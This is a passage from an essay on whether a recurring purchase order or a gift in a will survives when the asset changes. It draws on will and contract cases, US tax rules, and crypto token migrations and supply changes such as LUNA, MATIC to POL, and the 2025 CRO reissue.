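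Later cases are no easier to sort by the words "form" and "substance". According to Midpage's summary of *In re The Estate of Mason R. Foertsch* (2017), an Indiana man left the funds in his Merrill Lynch account to a trust. His broker moved to Raymond James in 2008, and the whole account moved too. By the time he died in 2015, he had bought and sold investments in the account and made deposits. The court called the move a change of form, so the gift survived. It treated the account as a continuing container whose contents could change, which is close to how an object reading treats a fund.

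In an English case, a description stopped fitting part of the land it had once covered. Law Journals' *Cronin v De Hamel* (2017) reports a dispute over a gift in a will of land known as the Brindle Estate, some of which had been part of a motorway for more than 15 years. The court imagined pointing to the tarmac and asking a reasonable reader of the will whether it was part of the estate. The likely answer was "No. That is the M65." Maya might say something similar if someone showed her a toll road and asked whether it was her water fund. But the motorway already existed when the owner wrote her last will, so the court was asking what her words meant at the outset, whereas Maya wrote her order before the change.

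The disagreement over whether the owner's intention matters has never been fully settled. In *Jennings v. National Bank of Commerce of Pine Bluff* (Pilkinton, 1980), an Arkansas woman had left Medora Jennings an interest in some land in her will, then sold it for $66,825 about seven weeks before she died. The money could be traced to a certificate of deposit, but the court held that the gift had failed by ademption. Judge Hays dissented. A friend had testified that the woman reaffirmed her wishes a few weeks before her death, and Hays argued that ademption was an arbitrary rule for cases where nobody could reliably tell what the owner intended. If he was right about its purpose, the rule is of little use to an executor who can message Maya and ask what she intended.

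### Horn's shares under a modern statute

Many US states have replaced part of this case law with a statute based on the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for wills and estates. Florida's version, in the Florida Senate's *Change in securities; accessions; nonademption* (2024), applies when someone meant to give particular securities and not just their value. The recipient gets whatever remains of those securities, along with:

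- additional or other securities of the same entity that the owner has because of action by that entity, except any acquired by exercising purchase options;
- securities of another entity that the owner has as a result of a merger, consolidation, reorganization or similar action initiated by the entity;
- securities of the same entity acquired through a reinvestment plan.

Other distributions before the owner's death, in cash or otherwise, are not part of the gift.

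If Horn had died in Florida today, most of the gift would probably have survived. The table applies the statute to the facts in Linn's opinion. The results are inferences, since no court has ruled on them.

| What Horn received | How he got it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 32.68 preferred shares of Columbia Gas & Electric | In exchange for Ohio Fuel shares | Goes to Clemens's estate |
| The remaining 0.32 of a preferred share | Bought for $31.96 to make up 33 shares | Probably not part of the gift |
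| 228 common shares of Columbia Gas & Electric | 73 from the exchange, then a split and a stock dividend | Probably goes to Clemens's estate |
| $13.05 | Cash for a fraction of a common share | Not part of the gift |
| Certificate for 45 shares of Columbia Oil and Gasoline | Distributed by Columbia Gas & Electric | Uncertain |
| Further shares | Bought by exercising purchase rights | Probably not part of the gift |

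Someone could still dispute whether Ohio Fuel initiated the consolidation, since the statute requires that "the entity" did so. The record left it unclear how the companies had carried out the consolidation, and a committee acting for shareholders who had deposited their stock played some part. The later split and distributions could also be disputed, because they were actions of Columbia and the will named Ohio Fuel. A court would have to treat them as consequences of the original consolidation, which seems the natural reading for the common shares but is less obvious for the certificate in a fourth company.

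Under this statute a court asks how the owner came to have the new shares, and no longer has to compare the old business with the new one. That is much easier to establish, and it makes sense for heirs, who would otherwise lose a gift because of a transaction they had no part in. But a gift of shares in a water company could survive a merger into a tobacco company. If Maya's executor used the same rule to choose future purchases, he or she would keep buying the successor to her fund after any merger the fund's managers arranged, even if the successor had nothing to do with water.

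### One name and two ships

*Slater* and *Horn's Estate* are each about one thing that changes, but in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English contract case in the Court of Exchequer in 1864, two things had the same name from the start. According to the report, the buyers agreed to take 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". One ship called Peerless left Bombay in October and another in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, but the buyers refused it and said they had meant the October one.

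The seller's lawyer, Milward, argued that any ship called Peerless would do, because the parties had named a ship only so that the contract would end if it sank. Chief Baron Pollock compared this to selling goods in warehouse A and delivering goods of the same description from warehouse B. The buyers' lawyer, Mellish, said that the contract looked clear until one learned that there were two ships, and that evidence of what each side had meant then became admissible. If they had meant different ships, he argued, they had never agreed on the same thing and had no binding contract. The judges stopped him there and gave judgment for the buyers.

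The judges gave no reasons. People often cite the case for the rule that there is no contract if the parties attach different meanings to an ambiguous name, but that was Mellish's argument, and the judges didn't say whether they adopted all of it. Pollock's interruptions show only that he rejected the view that any ship of the right name would do, which is the symbol reading applied to ships. He also argued against substitution with his warehouse example.

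Maya's case starts out less ambiguous than *Raffles*, because in March only one fund had the ticker NWTR on her broker's system. If the chipmaker takes the ticker in June, that can't make her March agreement with the broker unclear. *Raffles* is closer to an order for a token whose symbol several contracts already share. If the buyer and the platform meant different contracts when the buyer placed the order, there may never have been a single instruction for later events to change.

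### References that follow later changes

Lawmakers also write instructions that refer to something outside them, often another law. When that other law changes, judges have to decide which version applies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jam et al. v. International Finance Corp* (2019) concerned a 1945 law that gave international organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Foreign governments could hardly be sued in American courts in 1945, but by 2019 they had lost much of that protection, including for many commercial activities. The International Finance Corporation claimed the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Court held that the law linked the two immunities continuously, so the organization had only the immunity that a foreign government has now.

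The Court supported its answer with the reference canon, a rule of interpretation. As the Federalist Society's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* summarises it, a statute that refers to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it stands when the question comes up, while a statute that refers to another by title adopts that other statute as it stood when the referring statute was enacted. Justice Breyer dissented and gave more weight to the law's history, purposes and consequences than to such canons. According to Justia's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the Court noted that an organization's charter can always specify a level of immunity different from the default.

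An order for "the companies in the index" is like a statute's reference to a general subject, while "NWTR" looks more like a reference by title. A reference by title adopts the other statute's text as it stood when the reference was made, so the canon would favour the fund as it was in March, including its contents. A frozen reference is therefore closer to the description reading than to the object reading.

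But a frozen reference in a purchase order may be impossible to carry out. A judge can look up a repealed statute and apply its old wording decades later, while Maya's broker can't buy the fund's March portfolio in July, because nobody sells units of it any more. So the analogy helps explain what Maya's order means, but not how to carry it out once the fund has changed.

### US tax tests for a changed instrument

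US tax law generally taxes a gain, or allows a loss, only when the owner sells the property or exchanges it for something materially different. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what counts as materially different. In December 1980, a savings and loan association swapped 90% interests in 252 mortgages for interests in 305 others. Each package was worth about $4.5 million, but the package the association gave up had a face value of about $6.9 million. The association claimed a tax loss of $2,447,091. Its regulator had allowed such institutions to leave these losses off their books as long as the mortgages were "substantially identical".

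The government argued that the association couldn't claim a loss on mortgages that were economic substitutes for each other. The Court disagreed, holding that two properties are materially different if they give their owners legally distinct entitlements. These mortgages did, because they involved different borrowers and homes. The regulator could still call them substantially identical for its own purposes. The Court preferred its own test partly because it is easy to apply, whereas the government's test would have required officials to find out what the parties, the market and the regulator all thought.

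The Court drew the test from 1920s cases in which a company had reorganized as a new corporation and given shareholders new shares. Shareholders had exchanged their shares for something different if a New Jersey company became a Delaware company, because a corporation has different rights and powers in each state, but not if both companies were in Ohio. Maya would hardly notice a move between states. She would care a great deal about her fund's switch from waterworks to toll roads, but she exchanges nothing when the fund sells waterworks, and each unit still gives her the same proportional interest in the same fund.

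For debt there are numbers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.1001–3* (2022), a significant modification of a bond or loan counts as an exchange of the old instrument for a new one. One test is the change in yield, the annual return implied by the remaining payments. If y is the yield before the change and y′ the yield after it, both in per cent, the change is significant if

|y′ − y| > max(0.25, 0.05 × y).

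The threshold is therefore a quarter of a percentage point for bonds that yield 5% or less, and a twentieth of the yield for bonds that yield more.

One of the regulation's examples is a ten-year bond for $100,000 that pays 10% interest a year. After five years, the borrower and the lender agree to reduce the final repayment to $80,000, with interest still at 10% but on the smaller sum. The holder can now expect four annual payments of $8,000 and a last one of $88,000. The new yield r is the rate at which these payments are worth the $100,000 at which the bond stood before the change:

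100,000 = 8,000/(1 + r) + 8,000/(1 + r)² + 8,000/(1 + r)³ + 8,000/(1 + r)⁴ + 88,000/(1 + r)⁵.

This gives r = 4.332%. The yield has fallen by 5.668 percentage points, and the threshold for a 10% bond is half a point, so for tax purposes the holder now has a different bond.

A change to a bond's terms can make it a different bond even if the yield stays the same. In another example, the parties to a 20-year bond agree after ten years to defer all remaining interest until maturity, with compounding. The yield stays at 10%, but the delay is too long. The regulation's safe harbour lets the parties defer a payment by up to five years or half the bond's original term, whichever is shorter. Replacing the borrower is usually a significant modification too, except in some mergers or when a buyer takes over substantially all of the old borrower's assets.

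The regulation also treats a series of small changes to the same term as one change, but the yield test ignores any that are more than five years old. Suppose a 10% bond stands at its face value and the parties cut its interest by 0.2 percentage points three times. If they do this in three successive years, the cuts total 0.6 points and the third creates a new bond. If they leave three years between cuts, the first no longer counts by the time of the third, and the remaining 0.4 points fall below the threshold. By going slowly enough, they could lower the rate a long way without ever creating a new bond. An executor watching for strategy drift would have the same problem if it compared a fund only with its recent past. Comparing the fund with the baseline would avoid this.

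Changes that the bond's own terms provide for mostly don't count as modifications. A bond whose interest rate an agent resets by auction every 49 days is the same bond after each reset, because the holder bought a bond with a changing rate. This supports the view that a fund investor accepts the managers' discretion as part of the purchase. But a change of borrower is a modification even if the original terms allowed it. Without such limits, an issuer could reserve the right to change anything, and no change would count as a modification.

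These thresholds apply only to debt. In the Federal Register (1996), the Treasury described parts of the final rules as a bright-line approach and noted that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had asked whether to extend them to other instruments. A bright line suits yield because yield combines most of what a bondholder is due to receive into one number. No single number does the same for a fund or a token, and fund law uses other tests. Maya could still set her own limit, such as "at least 80% in water utilities", and have her executor check the asset against it.

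### Was ether still the same property after September 2022?

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum changed how it adds transactions to its ledger. It replaced proof of work, in which computers compete to solve difficult calculations for the right to add the next block of transactions, with proof of stake, in which participants lock up ether to take part. The IRS doesn't appear to have ruled on ether by name, but its lawyers considered a case with the same main facts in a March 2023 memorandum, reprinted in Tax Notes' *No Gain or Loss Realized in Crypto Protocol Upgrade* (2023). In that case, a person owns ten units of a cryptocurrency called C when its blockchain moves from proof of work to proof of stake. The lawyers concluded that the person "continues to own the same 10 units" and has no gain, loss or income from the change.

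DLA Piper (2023) called the facts in the memorandum's example similar to Ethereum's upgrade, which also left holdings unchanged and produced no new tokens. McDermott's *IRS Releases Memorandum on the Tax Consequences of a Blockchain Protocol Upgrade* (2023) discussed the same upgrade. The memorandum states that nobody should use or cite it as precedent, so it is good evidence of how the IRS's lawyers would treat ether but doesn't settle the matter.

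Its argument that the units stayed the same is also poorly supported. The lawyers cite *Cottage Savings*, but they never compare what a unit of C entitled its owner to before and after the upgrade. They list among the facts that the units "remain unchanged" and conclude from this that there was no exchange. That may be enough for tax purposes, since the owner gave up nothing and received nothing. The Tax Adviser points out that the owner may have income to report when a protocol change does deliver units of a new cryptocurrency.

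Someone who had been buying ether every month because it ran on proof of work would have had good reason to stop that September. The memorandum's answer would not help that buyer, who already knows that the units in the account are the same and wants to know whether ether still has the feature that mattered.

### Keeping a thing and buying more of it

Most of these rules divide up property that somebody already has. Horn's Columbia shares had to go to one claimant or the other, and the court couldn't ask him which. Tax officials have to decide whether a bill is due this year. Maya's next $200 is still in her account, so her executor can leave it there for a week and ask her. If the executor wrongly treats a changed fund as a different one, Maya misses a purchase she can make later, whereas a court that makes the same mistake about a will takes the gift away for good. An executor can therefore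 pause over changes that a court would rightly ignore when deciding who inherits.

A ruling that a changed thing is still the same thing doesn't show that its owner wants more of it, and the courts and tax officials in these examples didn't have to decide whether the owner did.

The Florida statute contains the rule closest to a standing purchase order. A gift of shares in a will includes shares bought through a reinvestment plan, even if the plan bought them years after the owner wrote the will, but not shares the owner bought by exercising an option, because those required a new decision and new money. Like Maya's order, the plan keeps buying after the owner sets it up once, though it uses dividends instead of new savings. But the provision covers only securities "of the same entity", so a court would need another ground for including shares that a plan buys in a successor after a merger.

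## What happens when a token is migrated or its ticker passes to another token?

When developers replace a token, an exchange has to deal with its customers' balances and, unlike a court dividing an estate, with their standing orders to buy more. Exchanges publish notices of what they do with each, so the two treatments can be compared.

### How LUNA became LUNC

Until May 2022, LUNA was the token of a blockchain called Terra. Terra also had a stablecoin, UST, which was meant to stay at $1. To hold that price, its designers relied on a mechanism for exchanging UST and LUNA instead of keeping a dollar in the bank for every UST. In early May, UST fell far below $1, and LUNA lost almost all its value.

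On 16 May Do Kwon, who ran the company behind Terra, proposed a new blockchain without such a stablecoin. *Terra creator Do Kwon proposes ditching his UST stablecoin* (Locke, 2022) reported that the new chain would take the name Terra and the ticker LUNA. The old chain would become Terra Classic, its token would become LUNC, and both chains would keep running. According to CoinDesk's *Terra's New Luna Token Surges 40% After Listing on Binance*, 92% of more than 6,220 voters in an online poll opposed the change, but the network's validators, who confirm its transactions, passed it.

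Binance (2022) announced this timetable for its customers, in UTC:

- 26 May, 14:00: suspend deposits and withdrawals of the old LUNA.
- 26 May, 15:00: stop trading in it and cancel all pending spot orders (orders to buy or sell the token itself).
- 30 May, 09:30: reopen trading in the old token under the ticker LUNC.
- By 31 May, 08:30: give eligible customers a first instalment of the new LUNA.

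So the ticker LUNA had no spot market on Binance for several days. When the ticker came back, it referred to a token that hadn't existed when trading stopped.

Binance used two snapshots of its accounts, one from 7 May, before the collapse, and one from 26 May, to determine who would receive the new token. Most eligible holders would get 30% of their allocation at once and the rest monthly over two years, starting in December 2022. They also kept their old tokens, much as Alice Leavitt kept her 30 Standard Oil shares when the company distributed its subsidiaries. LUNC bought after trading reopened came with no new LUNA, because both snapshots had already been taken.

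### A $100 order on 31 May 2022

Suppose a saver called Daniel set up an order in March 2022 to buy $100 of LUNA on the last day of each month. On 31 May, CoinDesk reported prices of $8.18 for the new LUNA and $0.0002 for LUNC.

- Under the symbol reading, Daniel gets $100 ÷ $8.18, or about 12.2 new LUNA.
- Under the object reading, he gets $100 ÷ $0.0002, or about 500,000 LUNC.

(The second figure is rough. A price of $0.0002 could be rounded from anything between $0.00015 and $0.00025, which would give between 400,000 and 667,000 tokens.)

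Both purchases cost $100, so the number of tokens doesn't show which was the better buy. But they give Daniel stakes in different blockchains. One had just started, and the other was the chain he chose in March, whose stablecoin had since failed.

His order is at least in dollars, which limits the cost of a mistake. Suppose that after the crash, when LUNA was priced at $0.0002, a speculator had placed a standing order for 100,000 LUNA every month. The order would cost $20 a month under the object reading, but a purchase on 31 May would cost $818,000 under the symbol reading.

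Under the description reading, the order may require no purchase. If Daniel chose LUNA because it supported a working dollar stablecoin, the old token no longer did so by the time of Kwon's proposal, when UST was trading at about 10 cents. The new chain had no such stablecoin either, and Daniel hadn't authorized a substitute.

I think the new LUNA is better described as a second asset that holders of the old one received than as a continuation of what Daniel chose. The old ledger kept running with everyone's balances on it, and Kwon himself planned for the two chains to coexist. The developers and the name had moved to the new LUNA, but I don't find that a convincing reason to call it the same asset.

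Binance's decision to cancel pending spot orders meant that it didn't have to choose between these readings. Its notice doesn't mention recurring purchases.

### MATIC becomes POL

Polygon replaced MATIC in a much more orderly way. Polygon runs networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, and users paid its fees in MATIC. On 4 September 2024 it began replacing MATIC with POL, one for one. POL took over MATIC's role in paying fees, securing the network and voting on its rules.

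However, the supply rules changed. MATIC had a fixed cap of 10 billion tokens. POL started with 10 billion, but when Binance (2024) announced that the swap was complete, it stated that POL has annual inflation of 2% for its first ten years and warned that the new tokens may dilute existing holdings. POL could therefore replace MATIC for someone who had chosen it for its role in Polygon, but not for someone who had chosen it for its cap.

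What a holder had to do depended on which network the MATIC was on. It was the native coin on Polygon's own network, and Transak's *MATIC → POL Migration Effective September 4th, 2024* told holders there that it would become POL automatically. On Ethereum, MATIC was a token with its own contract address, and POL had a different one, so somebody had to exchange the old token for the new. Both kinds had traded under the ticker MATIC. For six days in September, Binance kept using that ticker for deposits and withdrawals of POL on Polygon's network.

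Binance (2024) published its plan for the swap on 28 August. It would convert every MATIC balance to POL at 1:1, stop trading in MATIC on 10 September and open trading in POL three days later. Its recurring-purchase service, Auto-Invest, would drop MATIC on 4 September. Customers could remove their plans before then, and Binance said that if they didn't, the next recurring purchase "will fail".

Binance did restore some other arrangements. If customers had held MATIC in its interest-paying Simple Earn accounts, it would put their POL into the equivalent accounts and restart any fixed term. A 30-day deposit with seven days left, for example, would become a new 30-day deposit, though until 27 September customers could withdraw early without losing rewards. The notice described no such step for recurring purchases. Binance (2025) announced the same treatment when a token called BNX became FORM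 the following March. It would swap balances at 1:1, restore interest-paying deposits and let the next Auto-Invest purchase fail.

Other platforms moved from MATIC to POL on different dates, some more than a year later. The table compares Binance's plan with *Crypto.com Is Supporting the Polygon (MATIC) to Polygon Ecosystem Token (POL) Migration* (2024), BISON's *MATIC to POL*, and the notices from Bitso, Swyftx and Safello. It also includes the schedule for the wealth app Finary, from Schaming's *What happens to my MATIC tokens on Finary Crypto*.

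| Platform | MATIC balances | Orders to buy MATIC | Buying POL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Converts at 1:1 | Cancels pending orders; lets recurring purchases fail | From 13 September 2024 |
| Crypto.com | Converts at 1:1 | Terminates recurring buys | By 12 September 2024 |
| BISON | Moves to POL | Deletes savings plans | Customers can set up a new plan |
| Bitso | Converts at 1:1 on 26 March 2026, unless the customer withdraws them first | Cancels pending orders on 11 November 2025 | Already possible before the conversion |
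| Swyftx | Converts at 1:1 and renames the asset | Pauses trading on 10 September 2024; no mention of recurring orders | From about 13 September 2024 |
| Safello | No conversion; customers can withdraw and convert for themselves | Ends purchases on 10 October 2025 and all trading on 19 October | Not listed, though under consideration |
| Finary | Converts at 1:1 on 20 August 2025 | Ends purchases on 14 August 2025 | From October 2025 |

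### Did any platform carry the orders over?

None of these platforms announced that it would move existing recurring buys to POL. Three said the plans would end or fail. The others didn't mention them, which doesn't prove that the orders ended. Swyftx renamed the asset in its app, and if its recurring orders pointed to an internal record, as in Dinari's system, they could have resumed under the new name without any announcement. Swyftx's *Token swap* reported that the platform had cancelled all open orders when it converted another token, AirDAO's AMB, in December 2025.

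The closest example of an order carrying over comes from Zero Hash, which provides crypto services to other companies. It used the code MATIC.POLYGON for the coin on Polygon's own network and MATIC.ETH for the token on Ethereum. It told clients that MATIC.POLYGON would "continue to work uninterrupted" after the change to POL, while it would later halt transactions in MATIC.ETH to carry out the migration. An app that sent a monthly order for MATIC.POLYGON would presumably have kept buying, and its users would have received POL. If so, the order survived because nobody changed the code, not because anybody decided that customers wanted POL.

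Binance was able to move recurring plans when it wanted to. When it replaced Auto-Invest with a service called Convert Recurring, customers could put off moving their plans for a period, but according to Binance's *Migration*, it would automatically move any that remained at the end. The change affected how Binance bought the assets and priced the trades, but not which assets it bought, so carrying the plans over was much easier to justify than if the assets had changed.

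Recurring orders may be ended in a migration for mostly technical reasons. A plan to buy MATIC needs a market in MATIC, and Binance closed that market several days before it opened one in POL. The notices don't give reasons, so they are not evidence of a considered theory of consent.

### When one old token becomes 24,000 new ones

When a token migrates at 1:1, it is easy to treat the new token as the old one under another name. At other ratios, it is easier to see that converting a balance is different from continuing a standing order.

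MakerDAO, a lending project on Ethereum, renamed itself Sky and replaced its voting token, MKR, with SKY. The original rate was 24,000 SKY for each MKR, and Kraken converted its customers' balances at that rate in September 2025. The project later imposed a penalty on late conversions, which had reached 4% when Independent Reserve's *MATIC to POL and MKR to SKY* announced a conversion for 16 August 2026. Independent Reserve's customers would therefore receive 24,000 × 0.96 = 23,040 SKY for each MKR.

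Suppose an exchange wanted to convert a standing order for 0.05 MKR a month into an order for SKY. The new order would be for 1,200 SKY at the original rate, or 1,152 at the August 2026 rate. The original rate seems right, because the penalty is for converting MKR late, and someone who buys SKY on the market has nothing to convert. An order may therefore need a different ratio from a balance. An order for $100 a month avoids the problem because it needs no ratio.

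CoinJar's *MKR → SKY, DAI → USDS* describes how the platform treated MKR and SKY as separate tokens. CoinJar ended recurring buys of MKR and listed SKY. Customers who wanted to convert their MKR at the project's rate had to withdraw it first, or they could swap on CoinJar and pay its normal fees.

A token can migrate at a ratio other than 1:1 without changing much else. In March 2026 the MANTRA project renamed its token from OM to MANTRA and gave holders four new units for each old one. MANTRA described this as non-dilutive, since everyone's balance on its chain would grow by the same factor. A few weeks earlier, The Defiant's *MANTRA Jumps 33% after MEXC Supports Token Swap* had put OM's price at $0.06, so $100 bought about 1,667 OM. If the new unit traded at a quarter of that price, $100 would buy about 6,667 MANTRA, which is the same share of the total. A standing order set in dollars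 could therefore continue to buy the same thing, as it would after a share split. But Fireblocks' *Migration completed* also lists a supply cap of 10 billion tokens among the changes, and if that cap was new, the project changed more than the size of the unit.

### Converting a balance doesn't settle whether to buy more

Exchanges have a good reason to convert the balances of customers who never reply to their emails, because the old token may soon be hard to sell or use. Bitso warned that any MATIC sent to it after its migration would be permanently lost, and MANTRA told people who still held OM on Ethereum that they risked having their tokens stranded after January 2026. A customer with 50 MATIC who does nothing is usually better off with 50 POL than with 50 units of a token that the exchange no longer supports. The customer has put in no new money and can still sell the POL.

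Daniel's next $100, like Maya's next $200, is still in cash, so it isn't in that danger. Converting his balance protects what he already chose to buy, while continuing the order spends new money. An exchange can reasonably do one without the other, and several did. Finary's customers had POL in August 2025 but could not buy more until October. Kriptomat, a platform that follows Binance's migration schedule, disabled purchases of MKR immediately but let customers sell it until 14 September 2025, according to David, in *Maker (MKR) Token Migration to SKY*.

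Exchanges can also convert balances without agreeing on whether the new token is the same asset. Bitbuy told customers in *MATIC is becoming POL* that the conversion would appear in their history as a withdrawal of MATIC and a deposit of POL, and that their lifetime total of staking rewards would restart from zero. Coinmotion said in *Migration of Polygon MATIC to POL* that past MATIC transactions would appear as POL transactions. Bitbuy therefore treated POL as a replacement and Coinmotion treated it as the same asset under a new name, but both converted at 1:1. BISON described the migration as an upgrade and "not a swap", but still deleted its customers' savings plans.

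In a Dual Investment "Buy Low" subscription on Binance, a customer deposits money now and receives a token on a set later date, at a price fixed in advance, if the market price has fallen far enough. Binance said it would convert existing MATIC subscriptions into POL subscriptions, so some customers who had agreed to buy only MATIC could end up buying POL. Their money was already locked up, and they had accepted a single purchase on a known date, whereas an Auto-Invest plan would have kept drawing new money for as long as it ran. Binance's distinction was therefore closer to one between committed and uncommitted money than to one between holding and buying.

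### Should a recurring order follow the token?

The case for carrying the order over is that the customer wanted a stake in a project, and the new token is now the way to get it. Bitvavo defines a token swap as an exchange for "a new version of the same asset", and Kraken's *Trading for Polygon Ecosystem Token (POL) starts now* calls POL "an upgrade and renaming" of MATIC. Because the swap was 1:1, $100 of POL bought just after it gave roughly the same claim on Polygon as $100 of MATIC bought just before. If the order ends instead, a customer who set it up to avoid thinking about it may not notice, and may believe for months that they are still saving. An exchange that converts balances without asking has already assumed that most of its customers would accept the new token.

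However, the customer named MATIC, and POL has a different contract. Accepting MATIC's fixed supply cap doesn't mean accepting POL's 2% inflation. Holders could at least refuse the conversion, since Bitso, Bitbuy and Coinbase (2025) all let them withdraw their MATIC beforehand. Buyers would have no such chance if an exchange redirected their recurring orders without telling them. The exchange would also have a financial reason to treat those orders as covering POL if it earned fees on each purchase.

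Terra shows why it would be dangerous to have a general rule that orders follow the project. Such a rule would have moved Daniel's order to the new LUNA, which reached $30 on the exchange ByBit and then, according to CoinDesk, lost more than 80% of its value in less than two hours. Daniel had chosen a token with a working stablecoin, and his exchange would have put his money into a new token that most voters in the poll hadn't wanted.

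I think the order should follow the token only if someone has checked that the migration changes nothing except the token's name, its address or the size of its unit. Polygon's migration doesn't qualify, because of the new issuance. The customer might well want POL, so the exchange could fill in a replacement order and ask the customer to confirm it. Where the old token continues alongside the new one, as LUNC did, the exchange shouldn't redirect the order. If the exchange ends an order, it should tell the customer directly, as BISON promised to do before it deleted savings plans. Letting a plan fail at its next purchase gives the customer much less chance to decide.

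## Does a change in a token's supply rules make it a different asset?

MATIC holders received a token with a new name, so they could see that something had changed. In March 2025, the total supply of CRO, the token of the Cronos blockchain, rose from 30 billion to 100 billion. Holders kept the same tokens on the same blockchain under the same ticker, so a recurring order for CRO would have gone through as usual.

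The exchange Crypto.com developed the Cronos network, whose token is CRO. Users pay the network's fees in CRO, and Crypto.com customers who lock some up get better terms on its payment cards. Suppose a saver called Tom set up an order in 2022 to buy $100 of CRO every month because he had read that Crypto.com had destroyed most of the supply.

### How 70 billion tokens came back

Burning a token means sending it to an address from which nobody can recover it. In February 2021 Crypto.com announced that it would burn 70 billion of the original 100 billion CRO. *70 billion CRO to be burned* (2021), a repost of the announcement, says the company would burn 59.6 billion that day and the other 10.4 billion monthly, as a smart contract released them. The company called this a step towards full decentralisation. CryptoSlate (2021) quoted its chief executive, Kris Marszalek, boasting of the largest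 token burn in the history of cryptocurrency.

Four years later, in *The New Golden Age for Cronos*, Cronos proposed to issue 70 billion CRO to a new "Strategic Reserve". The reserve would help to launch exchange-traded funds that hold CRO and support a plan to make Cronos the main blockchain for AI agents. The tokens would sit in an escrow wallet and become available in equal monthly parts over five years. The proposal text on the blockchain, as reproduced in Polkachu's *Prop 29*, described what voters were approving as a software upgrade with "updates to the network parameters and token allocations", and did not give the figure of 70 billion.

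Holders on Cronos stake their tokens with a validator, which votes on their behalf unless they vote themselves. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens behind them. CryptoSlate's *Crypto.com CRO faces backlash amid 70 billion burned token restore* reported that 87% of participants were against the proposal early in the voting. Then two very large validators, Starship and Falcon Heavy, voted yes. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported that this put the proposal ahead by 50.92% to 48.56%, with turnout at 23.5%, below the required 33.4%. Two sources told Unchained that Crypto.com operated both validators.

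On the last day, validators backed by 3.35 billion CRO voted yes. The final vote was 62.18% yes, 17.61% no, 20.11% abstaining and 0.11% for a veto, on a turnout of 70.18%. (The yes figure comes from CryptoSlate's *Crypto.com influence stirs controversy in Cronos token burn reversal*. CoinDesk (2025) gave 61.18%, but with that figure the shares don't add up to 100%.) Turnout had been below 33.4% until the final hours, so more than half of the votes were cast in those hours.

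Unchained's *Crypto.com Overrules Its Community* cited three sources who put Crypto.com's share of the voting power at 70–80%. If they were right, the company could pass the proposal alone, even though 77.97% of individual validators had opposed it. Crypto.com didn't respond to Unchained's request for comment. In The Block's *Cronos blockchain to reissue 70 billion burned tokens from 2021* (2025), Andre Cronje, a co-founder of the blockchain project Sonic, complained that "all it needed was a single voter". The upgrade, complete by 18 March, created 70 billion new tokens and left the burned ones where they were.

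### The dilution arithmetic

The total supply rose 233%, from 30 billion to 100 billion tokens. If Tom had h tokens, his share of the total fell 70%, from h/30 billion to h/100 billion.

All the new tokens went to the reserve, so existing holders now own a smaller percentage of the supply. A split that gave every holder ten tokens for three would also have turned 30 billion into 100 billion, but each holder's percentage would have stayed the same. When a company sells new shares, it receives cash in which the old shareholders have an interest. Nobody paid for the reserve's CRO, so existing holders benefit only if whoever runs the reserve spends the tokens in ways that make CRO more valuable.

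The effect on circulating supply, the tokens people can trade, is slower. Unchained put that supply at 27 billion during the vote, and ForkLog (2025) put the monthly release from the reserve at about 1.17 billion. If every vested token counts as circulating and we ignore staking rewards, the supply after n months is 27 + 1.17n billion.

| Months after the reissue | Circulating supply | Fall in a fixed holding's share of it |
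|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 billion | 4% |
| 12 | 41 billion | 34% |
| 24 | 55 billion | 51% |
| 60 | 97 billion | 72% |

The price would have fallen by 70% if the combined value of all CRO had stayed the same and traders had valued locked tokens like any others, but CryptoSlate reported a drop of just over 8%, to $0.07, after the vote. Traders had known about the proposal for two weeks, so the price may already have reflected some of the effect. They may also have expected the reserve to keep its tokens or spend them on things that would attract buyers. Later news moved the price much more. In August 2025, when Trump Media agreed to buy about 684 million CRO, The Block's *Trump Media, Crypto.com plan $6.4 billion CRO token treasury* valued them at $105 million, or roughly $0.15 each. A year later, CRO was below $0.05.

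Dilution hurts people who already hold a token more clearly than people about to buy it. At $0.08, about the price during the vote, Tom's $100 bought 1,250 CRO. At $0.07 it bought 1,429, but those made up about two-thirds less of the total supply. If the market had priced in the new supply correctly, his $100 still bought $100 worth of CRO. His old tokens had lost value, but the vote alone didn't make his next purchase a bad deal. The reason to question the order is that he may not want a token with this supply at any price.

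### What has happened to the reserve since?

Cronos Labs, the blockchain's main developer and a subsidiary of Crypto.com, operated the reserve in May 2025, according to Bits + Bips' *CRO ETF Launches After Crypto.Com Revives 70 Billion Burned Tokens*. Protos' September 2026 article *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind* argued that Crypto.com controlled the reserve in practice, because the exchange and its affiliated validators had most of the votes on the chain that sets the reserve's terms.

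Under the published schedule, about 21 billion CRO should have vested by early October 2026. Undated figures on Edubourse's *Cronos (CRO)* imply a circulating supply of about 50.7 billion, close to the supply the schedule gives after 20 months. Vesting only makes tokens available, so neither number measures how many have been sold.

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the largest plan for CRO, in which a new public company would raise $6.42 billion, including a $5 billion credit line, to buy and hold the token. Protos' *Is a crisis brewing at Crypto.com?* reported a year later that the partners had cancelled the deal. Trump Media separately bought 684 million CRO from a company apparently linked to Crypto.com, and it isn't clear whether any of those tokens came from the reserve.

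### A capped token or an amendable one?

Tom could argue that his order no longer refers to anything, because he chose a token with 70% of its supply destroyed and that token is no longer available. A share gives its owner a claim on a business, so a change in the number of shares is only one of many facts about the investment. CRO gives no comparable claim, and Unchained pointed out that none of Crypto.com's revenue from trading fees goes into the token, so scarcity was a large part of what a buyer like Tom was getting.

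But "lost its object" is too strong, because the same ledger records the same balances and a new CRO is interchangeable with an old one. Tom has the units he had before, as the owners of ether did after Ethereum's 2022 upgrade. The order would therefore keep running under both the object reading and the symbol reading, and the executor has a reason to stop only under the description reading.

Crypto.com could answer that Tom bought a token whose rules its holders can amend by vote, so he still has exactly what he paid for after they amended them. This argument has some merit, since a buyer who wanted a supply that nobody could vote to increase had chosen the wrong kind of token. US tax rules for bonds treat most changes that a bond's own terms provide for in a similar way.

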